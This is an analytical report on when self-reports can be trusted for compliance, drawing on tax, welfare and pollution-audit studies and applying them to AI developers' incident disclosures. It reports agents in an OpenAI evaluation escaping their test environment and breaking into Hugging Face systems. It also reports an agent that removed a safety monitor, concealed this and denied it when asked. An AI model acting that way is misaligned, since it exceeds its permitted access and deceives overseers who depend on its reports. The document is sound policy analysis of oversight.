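# Self-reports as a basis for compliance when the account cannot be checked

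## What makes a report uncheckable

Many rules apply or don't apply depending on what people say about themselves. A taxpayer declares her income, an asylum seeker explains why he left, a factory states how much it discharged into the river, and a new customer tells an insurer about earlier accidents. Each of these is a self-report, meaning a statement by a party about its own conduct, state or knowledge, on which a rule's application depends. The reporter is the person, firm or AI system making the statement, and the judge is whoever has to decide whether to believe it. A judge in this sense could be a tax inspector or an AI model that grades another model's work.

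A judge can verify some self-reports by looking up the facts, but must accept or reject others without checking them. The growth of AI has added many reports of the second kind.

Suppose a regulator asks an AI developer whether any of its agents left their test environment in the past month. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The test environment should keep it off the open internet.) The developer answers no. The developer alone holds the logs that would show whether this is true, so the regulator has only the developer's answer to rely on.

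In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, traces the events to 8 July, when the agents got onto the public internet. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. A regulator who had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had broken into another company's systems might well have received a signed answer of no that was sincere but wrong.

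Four months later, outsiders still depended on the company for the basic count. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported the 80 cases, that they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The state's evidence that OpenAI told the public too little therefore rests partly on a number OpenAI supplied. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the true extent of the violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI's spokesman responded in the Associated Press' *California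 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did. People outside the company are poorly placed to judge which of them is right.

### Four kinds of fact

How hard a self-report is to check depends mostly on the fact it describes. A judge can look up some facts for almost nothing, while checking others takes real money or labour. Some facts stay hidden until harm or a leak reveals them. Outsiders can never directly observe a few others, such as a person's beliefs, pain or intentions.

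| Kind of fact | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | Whether a taxpayer owns a registered house | Whether a developer sells a given model to the public |
| Checkable at a cost | How much sugar a packaged food contains | Whether any agent reached the internet during a month of tests |
| Checkable only later | Whether a cellar that the seller calls dry will flood in winter | Whether a model's safeguards will hold against determined misuse after release |
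| Never directly checkable | Whether a patient is in pain | Whether an AI system meant to mislead its user |

A report is uncheckable if the judge has no affordable way to compare it with independent evidence before deciding. Reports of pain and intentions always meet this definition, as do reports of facts that surface only after the decision. Reports of other facts meet it when the judge cannot afford to check them.

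Food labels show how much the judge's budget matters. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration let its random sampling of labels decline while enforcement dwindled. Congress's audit office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. Any competent laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit, but if the government stops paying laboratories to do it, in practice it has to rely on the manufacturer's figure.

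A fact can also move from one kind to another, and most of what regulators can do about uncheckable accounts is to move it. For example, if nobody logged the traffic of the agent that may have reached the internet, the answer may be lost for good. If the developer kept logs, it can find out with some effort, and an outsider can find out if the developer grants access. After the July incident, OpenAI gave two outside groups access. One of them, Redwood Research, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done, so its researchers could read for themselves much of what would otherwise have been hearsay. But Redwood had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming that report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

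METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has set out what a thorough independent inquiry would require, according to The Decoder. Investigators would have to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. That is far more access than a regulator has with only one word to go on, and such an inquiry is expensive for both sides.

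*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of shared documentation standards for AI, proposes that developers cryptographically sign their safety documents, so that nobody can alter a published claim without detection and anyone can trace a discrepancy to whoever made it. A signature can make a false claim "provable rather than merely disputable" once other evidence turns up, though, as the paper concedes, it cannot make a bad test good. In this report's terms, signatures raise the detection probability, which is the chance that a false report, or a failure to report, is later exposed.

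If a developer stops keeping logs, facts that were hard to check can also become impossible to check, even if the developer never makes a false statement.

### Four ways for a report to be wrong

The developer's statement "no agent left" can be wrong in several ways, and a remedy for one kind of error can be useless or harmful for another.

A report may be a lie, as when a developer knows that an agent escaped and denies it. The right remedy in this case is the familiar one of a penalty combined with a decent chance of exposure. Signed records and whistleblowers both make exposure more likely.

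When asked for an account of its testing, the developer may instead make only true statements about the tests and leave out the escape. A penalty for false statements doesn't cover that omission. To penalize it, either the judge must have asked a question specific enough that silence counts as an answer, or the law must require developers to report every event of a given type. Even then, somebody must discover the omission. Guha and colleagues point out that detecting misstatements and omissions takes auditors or insiders willing to talk.

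Favourable classification is harder to establish. The reporter admits all or most of the facts but describes them so that the rule does not apply. When the US government told its agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI, Customs and Border Protection declined to class its facial scanning as AI, so the inventory did not list it. The developer in the example could use a similar approach. OpenAI gave some of its test runs limited internet access through a controlled route, and in May agents used that route to do things on Hugging Face's site that nobody had intended. A lawyer could argue either way about whether those agents "left" the test environment. Punishing the reporter for dishonesty is awkward when the classification is arguable, so the better remedy is usually to redraft the definition, or to ask for the underlying events and let the judge classify them.

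Lies, omissions and favourable classifications together make up misreports. An honest error is something else, a report that is wrong although the reporter believes it. On OpenAI's own account, a denial in mid-July could have been one, though of an uncomfortable sort. Around 26 May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents that were using a software server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Yet in early July, OpenAI writes, the significance of this traffic was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Had those leaders signed a denial they might have believed every word, while other people on the payroll knew better. (The account of what the leaders understood is, of course, one more self-report.)

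Larger fines for lying do nothing about an error like that, but a way for the team's observation to reach the person who signs would help. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers may misreport inadvertently as well as deliberately. It suggests sanctions for negligence as well as deceit, to encourage developers to build proper internal processes. It also warns that developers who must disclose the results of their safety tests may test less rigorously, and a company that doesn't look for problems can truthfully report that it found none.

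This sorting is hard to apply because a lie differs from an honest error in what the reporter believes, and beliefs belong in the bottom row of the table. Judges infer them from indirect evidence, such as an internal message that predates the denial. Even that inference is less clear when the reporter is an AI system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (October 2026) described an agent inside OpenAI that had removed a safety monitor, reported its job done without mentioning the removal, and denied it when its user asked directly. The report was an omission and the denial was a false statement. Whether the agent also lied depends on what, if anything, it intended, and OpenAI, which has far better access than any regulator, said it had no satisfying explanation.

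The gap between the disputed figures, 80 and 27, is hard to explain for a similar reason. If both figures count the same sort of event over the same period, the gap is an omission. If OpenAI used a narrower definition in public, it is a matter of classification. Some of the difference may also be timing. OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by its models (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*) in September, with a first batch of six reports, and a company still going through its records will have found more incidents by November. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, though a court may eventually settle the question.

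### Why rules rely on self-reports

Rules that don't depend on self-reports are difficult to write, partly because the reporter usually knows the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the data they trained on, the safety problems that came up during development, and how the models did in internal tests. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. When fifteen US states wanted an account of the Hugging Face breach, they had no better source than OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced their demand to the company in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

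A regulator may not even know whom to ask about models that a company uses only in-house, because these models, unlike those on sale, leave no public traces. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. To show that a law covers a developer, a regulator needs facts such as how much computing power went into training and what the model can do, but it often cannot compel the developer to hand over those facts until it has shown that the law applies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents. Before any incident report arrives, though, a developer has to volunteer that the law applies to it.

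Checking a report independently can also take a lot of work. Before the federal inventories existed, a team of some 30 Stanford students needed more than a year to compile a list of how US agencies used AI. A disclosure rule shifts that work to the party that already has the information, and Guha and colleagues observe that it also means the regulator doesn't have to understand the technology in detail. Disclosure rules are also easier to pass. Lawmakers must agree that the harms of police facial recognition outweigh the benefits in order to ban it, but they need only agree that the public ought to know about its use in order to require disclosure. However, disclosure saves less work than it appears to, because anyone who wants to know whether the disclosures are true still has to investigate.

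No one else can inspect a fact that exists only in the reporter's mind, however much they spend. A rule can avoid relying on such facts. For example, an insurer could pay the same sum to every customer with the same fracture, without asking how much it hurts. Customers would then have no reason to exaggerate their pain, but those in the most pain would be paid too little. When the fact matters enough, rule-makers ask people to report it anyway.

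Guha and colleagues themselves question whether an answer that nobody can check is worth having, and warn that incomplete disclosures can give false assurance, which is worse than none. But a written answer can still be useful because it records what the reporter claimed and when. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this argument for regular reports on the models that companies run in-house. If a safety claim later turns out to be incomplete or misleading, regulators have a record to hold against the developer. The answer's value then depends on the chances that contrary evidence will appear, which are fair for a break-in at another company, which has its own logs, but poor for an escape that affected nobody.

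### Two errors a judge can make

A judge who can't check an account may believe a false one or reject a true one. The judge can't rule out both errors, and each error harms different people.

If an asylum official believes a false story, the harm is spread thinly across the public, but if the official rejects a true one, a single person bears the harm and may die. The pattern is roughly reversed for an AI developer. A regulator that believes a false report that "no agent left" exposes third parties to harm, such as Hugging Face and its customers, who had no say in the matter. Rejecting a true report puts the developer through an inspection or a delay, and may keep a useful product from its users for a while.

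The same level of doubt should lead to different verdicts when the harms of being wrong differ. Let p be the judge's probability that the account is true, B the harm of believing a false account and R the harm of rejecting a true one. Believing carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × B and rejecting carries p × R, so believing is better when p is greater than B / (B + R). If wrongly rejecting an asylum claim is ten times as bad as wrongly accepting one, the official should accept any story with more than about a 9% chance of being true. If a false all-clear from a developer is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, the regulator should inspect unless it is about 91% sure the all-clear is true. The tenfold ratios are only illustrations, and much of the political argument about asylum or AI is over how large B and R really are.

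People who judge reports also find out much more often that they accepted a false one than that they rejected a true one. If a regulator believes a false safety claim and something goes wrong, there may be headlines and a lawsuit. But nobody finds out that a model would have been safe if the regulator rejects a true claim and the model is never released. Similarly, an asylum official who wrongly turns away a claimant will probably never hear what happened to her, because she is in another country. Both are likely to grow more careful about the kind of mistake they hear about, even if the other kind does more harm.

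## When a false report pays

A reporter with something to hide also weighs the consequences of admitting it against the risk of being caught denying it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats every offence as a choice of this sort, from murder to tax evasion and traffic violations. A person offends if he expects to gain more from the offence than from anything else he could do with the same time and resources. Becker sees no need for a special theory of the criminal mind, because he thinks offenders want much the same things as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

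For false reports the idea comes down to one inequality. A misreport pays when

G > p × F + c

G is the reporter's gain from giving the false account instead of the true one, p is the probability of detection, and F is the penalty that follows detection. The burden that lying itself places on the reporter, such as guilt or the strain of keeping a story straight, is c. Becker has no separate term for it. He puts a person's willingness to break the law into a catch-all variable, together with income and other influences. But c matters a great deal for uncheckable accounts, because it is nearly the only deterrent when p is close to zero.

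The developer from the previous section must say whether any agent left its test environment. Suppose a false answer carries a penalty of $1 million, the most that California's law on frontier AI allows for one violation. If the developer puts the probability of detection at 5%, the expected penalty for lying is $50,000. Leaving c aside, lying pays whenever it is worth more than that to the developer.

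Raising the probability of detection deters false reports only up to a point. Suppose an honest answer would delay a launch by ten days, and each day is worth $2 million to the developer. Lying gains the developer $20 million, so even if exposure were certain, it would pay the $1 million penalty and come out $19 million ahead. Only other losses could deter it, such as losing customers or being sued by people the agent harmed. These losses also occur only if someone exposes the false report, so they must be much larger to deter lying when exposure is unlikely.

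| Detection probability | Expected penalty | Other losses on exposure needed to deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $399 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $79 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $39 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $19 million |

Deterrence depends on what the reporter believes the probability of detection to be. Excellent forensic tools don't deter someone who has never heard of them, and a regulator can deter people by bluffing for as long as they believe it. The gain from a false report also depends on how the law treats an honest one. If an honest report leads directly to a fine for the underlying violation, G includes avoiding that fine. This is why some schemes offer leniency, a reduced penalty for those who report themselves.

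### Bigger fines or better detection

In the inequality, halving p and doubling F cancel out. Since inspectors cost money and fines bring it in, a government might prefer to catch very few liars and impose ruinous fines on them. Becker argues that if offenders cared only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy would push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the fine until the expected fine deterred enough people. If offenders disliked risk, the case for rare, enormous fines would be even stronger.

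He also reports contrary evidence from studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that the chance of conviction had a larger effect than the size of the punishment. Experienced judges tend to think the same. In Becker's theory, this can only mean that offenders enjoy risk, at least in the relevant range. A simpler explanation is that people pay more attention to whether they will get caught than to what happens afterwards.

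Rare, enormous fines have further problems when applied to self-reports. A statute may cap the penalty, and no reporter can pay more than it owns. The harder problem is that a judge who cannot know what the reporter believed will sometimes impose a ruinous fine for an honest mistake, and the larger the fine, the worse the injustice.

In *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to tax. Their taxpayer decides how much of her income to declare without knowing whether the authorities will check. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, describes this as a choice under uncertainty by a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility.

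For example, suppose she earns $100,000 and faces a tax rate of 30%. If an auditor finds undeclared income, she pays 60% of it, which is the tax plus an equal fine. Each $1,000 she hides therefore saves her $300 if it goes undetected and costs her an extra $300 if it is found. Hiding income raises her expected income whenever the chance of detection is below one half, but her dislike of risk limits how much she hides. With logarithmic utility, a standard way to represent moderate caution, she would declare about $53,000 if the chance of detection were 40%, and nothing if it were below about 29%.

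The IRS, the American tax authority, audits well under 1% of individual returns. If that were the chance of being caught, even a cautious taxpayer would declare nothing. Yet the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that Americans pay 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. There is good evidence both that detection is more likely than the audit rate suggests and that people are more honest than this reasoning assumes.

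### What tax audits found

The best evidence on detection comes from a field experiment in Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The audits measured how much evasion an auditor could find, and the letters tested whether people report differently when they think detection is more likely.

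Evasion depended almost entirely on whether somebody else had also reported the income. Danish employers and banks send their own figures to the tax authority. In the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that such third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only about 2%.

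The letters are better evidence for the theory than differences between kinds of income, because different kinds of people earn each kind. People who choose to work for themselves, for example, may be less honest to begin with. The letters avoid this problem because they were sent at random. People who received one declared more of the income that only they reported, as did people audited the year before. Neither the letters nor the audits changed how much people declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was little left to correct. Letters that said an audit was certain had a stronger effect than letters that put the odds at one in two.

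This explains much of the puzzle about audit rates. An employee who leaves out part of her salary can be caught without an audit, because a computer can compare her figure with her employer's. Her chance of being caught is close to 100% even if the authority audits almost nobody. Most Danes may be unable to cheat rather than unwilling, as the study's title suggests.

The American figures follow the same pattern.

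| What the IRS receives from others | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reports, and tax withheld at source | 1% |
| Substantial third-party reports, no withholding | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | 55% |

Wages are the main case in the top row, and the bottom row includes the income of people who run their own small businesses. The bottom row accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion that the IRS expected Americans not to pay on time for 2022. Some of the gap between 1% and 55% comes from honest errors, because the IRS counts wrong figures whatever the taxpayer's intention, and a plumber with a van, a home office and a box of receipts can make many more of them than a salaried clerk. The difference between the Danish 37% and the American 55% is not evidence that Americans cheat more, because the IRS adds an estimate of what its auditors missed,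 while the Danish rate covers only what auditors found.

The American rates are also old. They come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS projected them forward assuming that people's behaviour had not changed. That assumption largely explains why the IRS (2024) reported that voluntary compliance was holding steady at 85%.

The number of IRS staff who examine returns and collect tax fell from 27,217 to 19,612 during fiscal year 2025, according to Taxgirl (2026). Examinations of taxpayers with incomes above $400,000 had risen from about 35,000 to 58,000 the year before, but then also fell. If the theory is right, wage earners should report about as honestly as ever, because computers still check their figures against employers' reports, while the self-employed should hide more income.

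Nobody can yet tell whether they have. Barry Johnson, a former head of research at the IRS, points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency has not published the update to its tax gap estimates that it had planned for autumn 2025. The update was still overdue in August 2026. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are.

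### People who tell the truth anyway

Even when the Danish taxpayers were the only source of information about their income, they declared most of what auditors could find. Some of them may have overestimated the risk of being caught, so tax data can't show how much of this was due to honesty. To measure honesty, researchers needed a setting where people knew they couldn't be caught.

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had each participant roll a die in private and report the number. Participants received that many Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. No one could tell whether an individual had lied, but the researchers could measure lying across the group because each number should come up about one time in six. If participants had cared only about money, everyone would have reported a five.

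Only 35% of participants reported a five, the roll that paid the most. Another 27% reported a four, and about 6% reported a six, which paid nothing. The share of sixes gives an estimate of how many people were honest. Hardly anyone would falsely claim a six, so those who reported one had presumably rolled it. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so 6% of sixes implies that about 39% of participants were honest. By similar arithmetic, about 20% lied to get the maximum payoff. The others seem to have lied by less than they could, for instance by turning a two into a four, which pays almost as well as a five and looks less suspicious.

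Many researchers have since run versions of the Swiss student experiment with dice, coins and cards. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference, although the highest were only around $50.

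The three economists then ran their own experiments to find out why. The explanation that fitted best was that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Wanting to look honest explains why some people claim a four. It also makes c less dependable than it first appears, because part of what holds people back is concern about how a report will look to others, and they can satisfy that concern by telling a more plausible lie.

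These results refute the view that everyone lies when it is safe and profitable. They are weaker evidence about what people do when a great deal depends on the answer. Lying about a die roll takes a few francs from a research budget, but an asylum seeker could lose her safety by telling the truth, and a company could lose a product launch. The finding that stakes hardly matter up to $50 may not hold at $20 million.

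### From people to firms

A company has no conscience of its own, so any discomfort about lying must be felt by the people who write and sign its reports. Shareholders get most of the gain and bear most of any fine. Someone who signs a false report may feel as uncomfortable as a student who lies about a die roll, but she may also feel that she is only passing on what her colleagues told her.

A large organisation can also produce a false report without any one person telling a lie. An engineer describes an escape as a minor anomaly, a manager leaves minor anomalies out of the summary, and an executive signs a summary that mentions no incident. Each choice is small and perhaps defensible. Reluctance to lie would have kept any of them from inventing the final statement, but it has little effect when each person contributes only a part.

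Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, had people report a die roll alone and then in groups of three whose members could chat first. People lied more in the groups. In the chats, members gave each other reasons why lying was acceptable and learned that others were willing to do it.

Business culture may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss a coin ten times in private, for up to $200. Those first asked about their leisure reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting, while those first asked about their job reported winning 58.2%. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the exercise with bankers elsewhere and did not find the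 same effect. The evidence therefore does not establish that thinking about work makes bankers dishonest, let alone people in general.

A false report is harder for a firm to keep secret than for an individual, because more people know the truth. If 30 employees know of an escape and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing a false report, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 45%. With a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty is about $450,000, compared with $20,000 if only one person knew. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) use this argument in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* to explain why large employers report wages accurately. An employer and a single worker could agree to hide part of a salary, but an employer with hundreds of workers and proper books would have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

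The 2% is invented, and the chances are not really independent, since colleagues share loyalties, lawyers and stock options. Still, the argument suggests that a corporate lie is much more likely to last if three people know about it than if thirty do, and a firm can keep the number small by restricting who can see the logs.

The reluctance to lie probably applies to firms too, but it is weaker, and a regulator would be unwise to count on it when the gain is large. The expected penalty applies better, since companies employ people to calculate it, but a $1 million fine that would terrify most individuals may be a minor expense to a company.

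### Statements that cost nothing

Even when nobody will ever detect a lie and the reporter feels no discomfort in telling one, a judge should not always ignore the report. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that they can carry some information as long as the two parties want roughly similar things.

Suppose a developer knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator decides how freely the developer may release the model, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants this number to match the model's safety. The developer wants it to be 0.1 higher, a difference economists call the bias, and the regulator knows this. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wants.

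An exact figure can't be credible in this situation. If the regulator believed the reported figures, a developer whose true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would report 0.7, and so on.

A vague report can work better than an exact one. Suppose the developer can report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator grants the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the low report and 0.65 for the high one. A developer whose model stands at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. A developer at 0.5 wants 0.6 and also tells the truth. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because a developer there wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants. A developer below 0.3 would still like to exaggerate a little, but its only false report is "above 0.3", which would overshoot what it wants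 by more than the truthful report falls short.

How much the developer can convey depends on the bias.

| Bias | The most that the developer can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3, or above 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing |

With two ranges, the boundary between them is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so at a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero and the low range disappears. At a bias of 0.1, the coarse report still cuts the regulator's average squared error by about 63% compared with no report. The low range is narrower than the high one, so a regulator learns more from an unflattering report than from a flattering one.

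These are the best cases. The regulator might also ignore everything it hears. The developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the regulator is right to ignore them. Some reporters want the same decision whatever the truth is. Nearly everyone who applies for asylum wants to receive it, so the claim "I was persecuted" can't by itself distinguish people who were persecuted from people who weren't. AI developers fall somewhere in between. A developer would suffer from a disaster with its own model, which gives it some reason to warn the regulator. But if most of the harm would fall on other people, the developer's bias may be well above the level at which its reports stop being useful to the regulator.

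*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by Navin Kartik, puts the cost of lying back into the model. In his analysis, reporters nearly always exaggerate, and a judge who understands this discounts their claims. Claims bunch together at the top of the scale, because a reporter with excellent facts has no higher claim to make than one with merely good facts. A developer that described its safeguards plainly and accurately would do badly under these conditions, since the regulator would discount its claims along with everyone else's.

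### When silence gives the reporter away

In cheap talk models, anyone can say anything. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, assumed instead that a party can withhold what it knows but can't lie about it, which leads to a surprisingly hopeful result.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each developer has a certificate that proves its score. No law requires anyone to publish. If all developers stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 50, so every developer with a higher score would publish its certificate. Customers would then realise that the silent ones score between 0 and 50 and assume 25. Those above 25 would publish next, then those above 12.5, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling. In the end, customers treat silence as an admission of a low score, and they learn how safe each developer is without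 inspectors or fines.

The assumption that a reporter cannot lie fails when the account cannot be checked. Without certificates, a developer that scores 10 can claim 90 as easily as one that really scored 90. A high claim then proves nothing, and since making one carries no penalty, a developer with a bad score has no need to stay silent. This removes the pressure on developers to disclose their true scores.

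Even when certificates exist, unravelling can also stop partway if the judge doesn't know whether the reporter has anything to disclose. Suppose half the developers never ran the test, and customers can't tell which half. A silent developer might be hiding a bad score or might have no score, so customers can't assume the worst. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 41. Developers above that score publish, and those below it stay silent, as the untested do. A developer that expects a poor result does at least as well by not running the test.

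Many claims about AI can be only partly proven. A developer may be able to prove that its model passed a certain test, but it is much harder to prove that the developer didn't run twenty others and publish only the best result. A judge who is suspicious only when developers stay silent could miss this selective reporting.

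## How misreporting follows the wording of a rule

For a reporter who has decided to mislead a judge, the rule is the best guide to what to say, because it sets out which facts lead to the outcome the reporter wants. False reports therefore tend to resemble each other, and they change when the rule changes.

Colombia offers a clear example. In the early 1990s its government decided to target welfare spending at the poor. Municipal interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

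At first, few people knew how the score worked. Many thought an interview was enough to qualify, and in many places local politicians held more interviews around election time. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, scores clustered at 47 and just below it, with a sudden drop above. Household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, showed no such clustering.

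In one municipality, officials had supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day. All of them scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found some 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff, compared with about half the people in a national survey. The evidence points to officials more than households, because the excess of scores below the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and some of the families may not have known that anyone had changed their answers.

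Other rules go through a similar cycle. Reporters learn the criterion from a published source or by noticing who succeeds, then copy the accounts that worked. Accountants, lawyers, helpful officials and other advisers speed this up by passing on what they learn from many cases. Reports cluster around answers that satisfy the rule, until the judge notices that too many people qualify and tightens the criterion. Reporters then learn the new one. Colombia later introduced a second version of its census of the poor, and researchers found that individuals manipulated that one too.

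Copying can produce the cycle even if no reporter understands the rule. Suppose 20% of claimants give one version of events, and officials accept that version 60% of the time and any other version 20% of the time. If each year's claimants copy someone who succeeded the year before, the favoured version will account for 43% of claims in the second year, 69% in the third and 87% in the fourth. The officials may think they are applying the same standard throughout, but by then they can learn little from whether a claim meets it.

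### Inventing the qualifying fact

Until 1987, Americans could reduce their tax by writing a child's first name on the return. The law allowed an exemption for each dependant (roughly, a person the taxpayer supports), but the tax authority could not easily check that the child existed or that nobody else had claimed the same one. Its audits suggest that incorrect claims became more common. The proportion of exemptions that auditors found to be wrong rose from 4.3% in 1965 to 11.2% in 1979.

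For the 1987 tax year, taxpayers had to give a Social Security number for every dependant over five. IRS research found that about 7 million dependants, or 9% of the total, disappeared from tax returns. The Los Angeles Times' *7 Million ‘Dependents’ Have Vanished After Rule Revised* reported that 11,627 families claimed at least seven fewer dependants than the year before. The newspaper acknowledged that some of those children might have grown up and left home, but considered it unlikely that seven in one family had done so in the same year.

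Some of the 7 million missing dependants were real. The IRS study found that government programmes such as welfare were supporting more than 7% of them, and that in another 2% of cases both divorced parents had claimed the same child. Snopes, a fact-checking site, notes that later reports also found real people among the missing dependants.

A better estimate has to allow for the dependants who disappear from tax returns every year. LaLumia and Sallee (2011), in *The Value of Honesty*, followed the same taxpayers over time. Among those who had claimed a dependant the year before, 20.3% lost at least one in 1987, compared with an average of 14.0% in other years. The excess was about 4.2 million dependants, around three-fifths of the IRS's 7 million, though the two figures come from different data.

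This estimate assumes that nothing else made dependants disappear in 1987. Some families might have left out real children who had no Social Security numbers yet, but those children should have reappeared on later returns, which showed no unusual rise in dependants. Working teenagers might have started claiming the exemption for themselves, but this would rarely have saved a family money, since only about 2% of young people living with their parents earned as much as their parents did. The same tax reform also excused some poor families from filing, and leaving them out reduces the estimate to 3.8 million.

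About 4 million of the claims were probably improper. Some of these may have been for real children who didn't qualify, such as a nephew who lived elsewhere, so the number of invented children could be smaller. Not all the improper claims were deliberate fraud, and about 4% of the cases that the IRS studied went to criminal investigators.

The new requirement worked even though the IRS, in the early years, checked only about 3% of the numbers by computer for double claims and similar violations. Inventing a name is easy, but an invented Social Security number is a false statement that a computer could expose at any time. Similarly, when France began to require receipts for charitable donations, reported donations fell by 75%.

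LaLumia and Sallee estimate that only 2.5% of taxpayers were using the loophole to claim improper dependants in 1986, although claiming an extra dependant would have saved the typical honest taxpayer about $275. About 2% of returns were audited, so the risk of being caught hardly reduced the expected gain from cheating. A rule can therefore lead to millions of false reports even when the great majority of people report honestly.

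### Gathering just inside a threshold

When a rule sets a numerical limit, a person can appear to comply by reporting a number slightly lower than the true one, which is simpler than claiming a child who doesn't exist.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. The penalties look severe, since the regulator can strike off a dishonest auditor or cut off a plant's electricity. But plants reported paying around 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

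For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement among 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system for two years, while the others kept hiring auditors as before.

Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. In the expected-penalty model,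 the reforms reduced the auditor's gain from a false reading and made exposure more likely.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. The results for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, show what the ordinary auditors had been doing. "Just under the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Audit system | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Rechecks just under the limit |
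|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

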